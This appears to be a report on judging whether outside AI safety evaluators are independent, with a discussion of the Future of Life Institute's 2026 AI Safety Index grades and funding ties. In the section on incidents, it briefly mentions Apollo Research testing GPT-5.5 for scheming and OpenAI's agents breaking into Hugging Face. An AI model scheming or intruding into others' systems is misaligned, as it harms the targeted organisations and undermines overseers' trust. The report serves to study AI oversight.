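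An evaluator's criticism matters more if it leads a company to delay a release, strengthen a safeguard or restrict a product. To check this, outsiders need to know when the evaluator told the company about a problem, what the company had planned at that point and what it then did. Otherwise the company can credit the evaluator with a change it was going to make anyway, or quietly fix a serious fault and leave the evaluator looking ineffective.

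Timing limits what an evaluator can change. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing of its model ended only after broad use inside the company had begun, so an adverse result could have delayed the public release but not the start of internal use. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use. Anthropic withdrew a model in June 2026, days after releasing it, on the orders of the US Commerce Department.

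This test also helps avoid the common mistake of treating any unfavourable report as proof of independence. An evaluator can criticise small problems harshly and still not mention large ones. A captured evaluator has good reason to include some criticism, since nobody would believe its reports otherwise.

If captured evaluators publish mild criticism freely but avoid findings serious enough to delay a release, such findings are better evidence of independence than mild criticism is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of independent evaluators' reports and 80% of captured evaluators' reports contain some criticism. A reader who starts out thinking that independence and capture are equally likely should put the chance of independence at only 54% after reading a critical report. If 30% of independent evaluators' reports and 5% of captured evaluators' reports contain a finding serious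 enough to delay a release, reading one would raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is somewhere in between, because it concerned an important risk but did not stop a release.

### Questions nobody asked

The other tests examine an evaluator's answers, so they can't detect questions it avoided. An outsider can find those by listing the main dangers and marking which ones the evaluator tested at each company. A gap at every company probably reflects cost or a lack of methods, but a gap at only one needs an explanation, especially if the subject would embarrass that company.

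The Institute found such a gap at all nine companies, none of which reported a human uplift trial for the flagship model the Institute examined. These trials measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with AI than without it. Anthropic had run them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. A company can reasonably skip an expensive trial for a modest upgrade, but an evaluator should record the omission, because several modest upgrades can add up to a large one.

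Sometimes an evaluator has a simple reason for not running a test. According to OpenAI, METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited staff and had prioritized a broader project with the company. Readers can assess that reason because OpenAI disclosed it, but they usually can't assess why an evaluator dropped a question during private negotiations.

The people drawing up the list of dangers may overlook some. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from the Global South are underrepresented among evaluators and in what evaluation frameworks cover. An evaluator could invite people outside its usual circle, such as teachers, hospital managers or insurers, to suggest questions. It could then publish its reasons for rejecting any of them.

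An evaluator may also ask the right question but get too little information to answer it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't obtain a pass by withholding information. Outsiders could count how often an evaluator reached that finding over several years. If it never did, despite limited access, it was probably treating missing information as favorable evidence.

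### Incidents after a favourable report

A serious incident after a favourable report does not by itself show capture, because this will sometimes happen to honest evaluators too. If an evaluator gives each of 20 models a 5% chance of a serious incident within a year, it should expect about one incident. If its estimates were right, three or more would occur only about 8% of the time. This check requires the evaluator to publish probabilities, because nobody can score a phrase such as "risk appears low".

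To count against an evaluator, an incident must also fall within what the evaluator tested. Apollo Research found no evidence that the version of GPT-5.5 it examined posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than earlier models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. To count the break-in against Apollo, a critic would have to show that the same model was responsible and that Apollo's tests should have revealed how large groups of agents behave. Even then, the break-in might not contradict Apollo's finding, because Apollo compared the model with earlier ones and did not declare it safe.

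If the incident was outside the evaluator's scope, the next step is to find out who set that scope. If an evaluator's reports are always accurate but the worst failures at the companies it evaluates always fall just outside what the reports cover, the evaluator may have agreed to examine the wrong things.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute rates AI companies without being embedded in any of them. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it gathered public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies by letter in the areas they knew about, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

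The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous July. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) |
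| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

One passage in the 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just short of the 2.3 needed for one.

The Institute publishes its evidence and the survey answers, so anyone who disagrees with a grade can redo it. This is an advantage over reports based on redacted records. But the Institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't assess measures that companies rarely disclose, such as how much they spend protecting their models from theft. If it doesn't cover such a measure, the reason may be a lack of evidence rather than favouritism.

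The method may also penalise companies for not cooperating. The four companies that did not answer the survey received the four lowest scores. xAI had answered it for every previous edition except the first, and its score fell sharply when it stopped. But careless companies may also be more secretive, and the scandal over undressing images may have lowered xAI's score too. The published grades are not enough to separate these explanations.

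Six of the seven companies in both editions scored higher in 2026, even though the reviewers wrote that the four leading American developers had weakened their promises to pause development. The companies may have improved in other ways, or the grading standard may have drifted. The panel and the indicators also changed slightly. The Institute could test for drift by mixing a few evidence sheets from 2025, with names and dates removed, into the next panel's work and checking whether they receive the same grades. Experts might recognise some of the companies, but even a rough check would help.

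The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which protects the reviewers but hides how much they disagreed. If four people graded an area and one changed a C to an F, the average would fall by half a point. Publishing the grades anonymously would let readers see whether a result depended on one reviewer.

### The Institute's own ties

The 2026 edition says that payment from companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limits outside testers' independence, and that other companies disclose too little about their testers' independence and freedom to publish. The warning about incentives is fair, but the Institute did not show that any paid tester's findings were wrong.

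The Future of Life Institute is itself unusually dependent on one donor. According to its *Financial Statements*, the Lightcone Foundation gave it $45.2 million in 2025, which was 99% of its revenue. The Institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board, and the accounts do not show whose money the foundation was passing on.

The Future of Life Institute says in *Finances* that it takes no donations from big technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and that no donor influences its positions except Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. Tallinn is an investor in Anthropic and also funds SaferAI. Anthropic came first in both editions, and the Institute used SaferAI's indicators in one of the six areas.

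The published grades allow a partial check. Anthropic would still come first if any one of the six areas were left out, so SaferAI's indicators don't explain its lead. The grades for current harms are less reassuring. Anthropic received a B- and Alibaba a C-, although their models scored almost the same on three sets of safety tests developed by outside researchers: 0.96 for Anthropic and 0.98 for Alibaba on the first, 0.86 each on the second, and 0.62 and 0.60 on the third. The grade also covers privacy, past incidents and military work, so the difference may be justified. But the reviewers knew which company they were grading, so the Institute could ask a second panel to grade that area without the names.

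The Future of Life Institute also campaigns. It calls the index "impartial" but explains in its summary that it wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Kleinman's *Statement* (2026), the Institute's response to the midterm elections, declared that "the pro-human movement is winning". Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence that the Institute organised. The two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade if reviewers weighted all the indicators in their area equally, but they would be better left out.

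Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI. Disclosure and recusal help less here, since *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Such a conflict would probably make the grades too harsh for every company, but the reviewers could still favour one of them.

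Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models for others to modify, because their customers add the safety controls. Such a penalty could explain part of Mistral's low grade, but probably not all of it, because its model also had the lowest score on each of the three sets of safety tests.

### What an evaluator should publish each year

Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest. A register would cover ties, but outsiders also need records of the work. An evaluator bound by confidentiality can publish totals and give the details to an outside body that the company doesn't control. Each year it should publish:

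- Every evaluation it started, including those it abandoned or did not publish, with the company, the model version and the dates.
- Who chose it for each evaluation, who paid and how much, and what share of its income came from each company and that company's staff or major shareholders.
- The access, staff hours and computing budget it had at each company, so that readers don't mistake a shorter search for a safer model.
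- The questions it considered and did not pursue, who dropped them and why.
- The pass marks it set before testing, the exact results and their margins of error.
- How many reports a second evaluator repeated, who drew the sample, and which way any disagreements went.
- The results of regrading a few old cases without names or dates, if it gives grades.
- The date it reported each serious problem to the company, what the company did about it and when.
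- How much the company redacted, on what grounds, whether this affected a conclusion, and who outside the company has the full report.
- The probability it gave to each serious risk, any later incidents at companies it had assessed, and whether its tests could have caught them.
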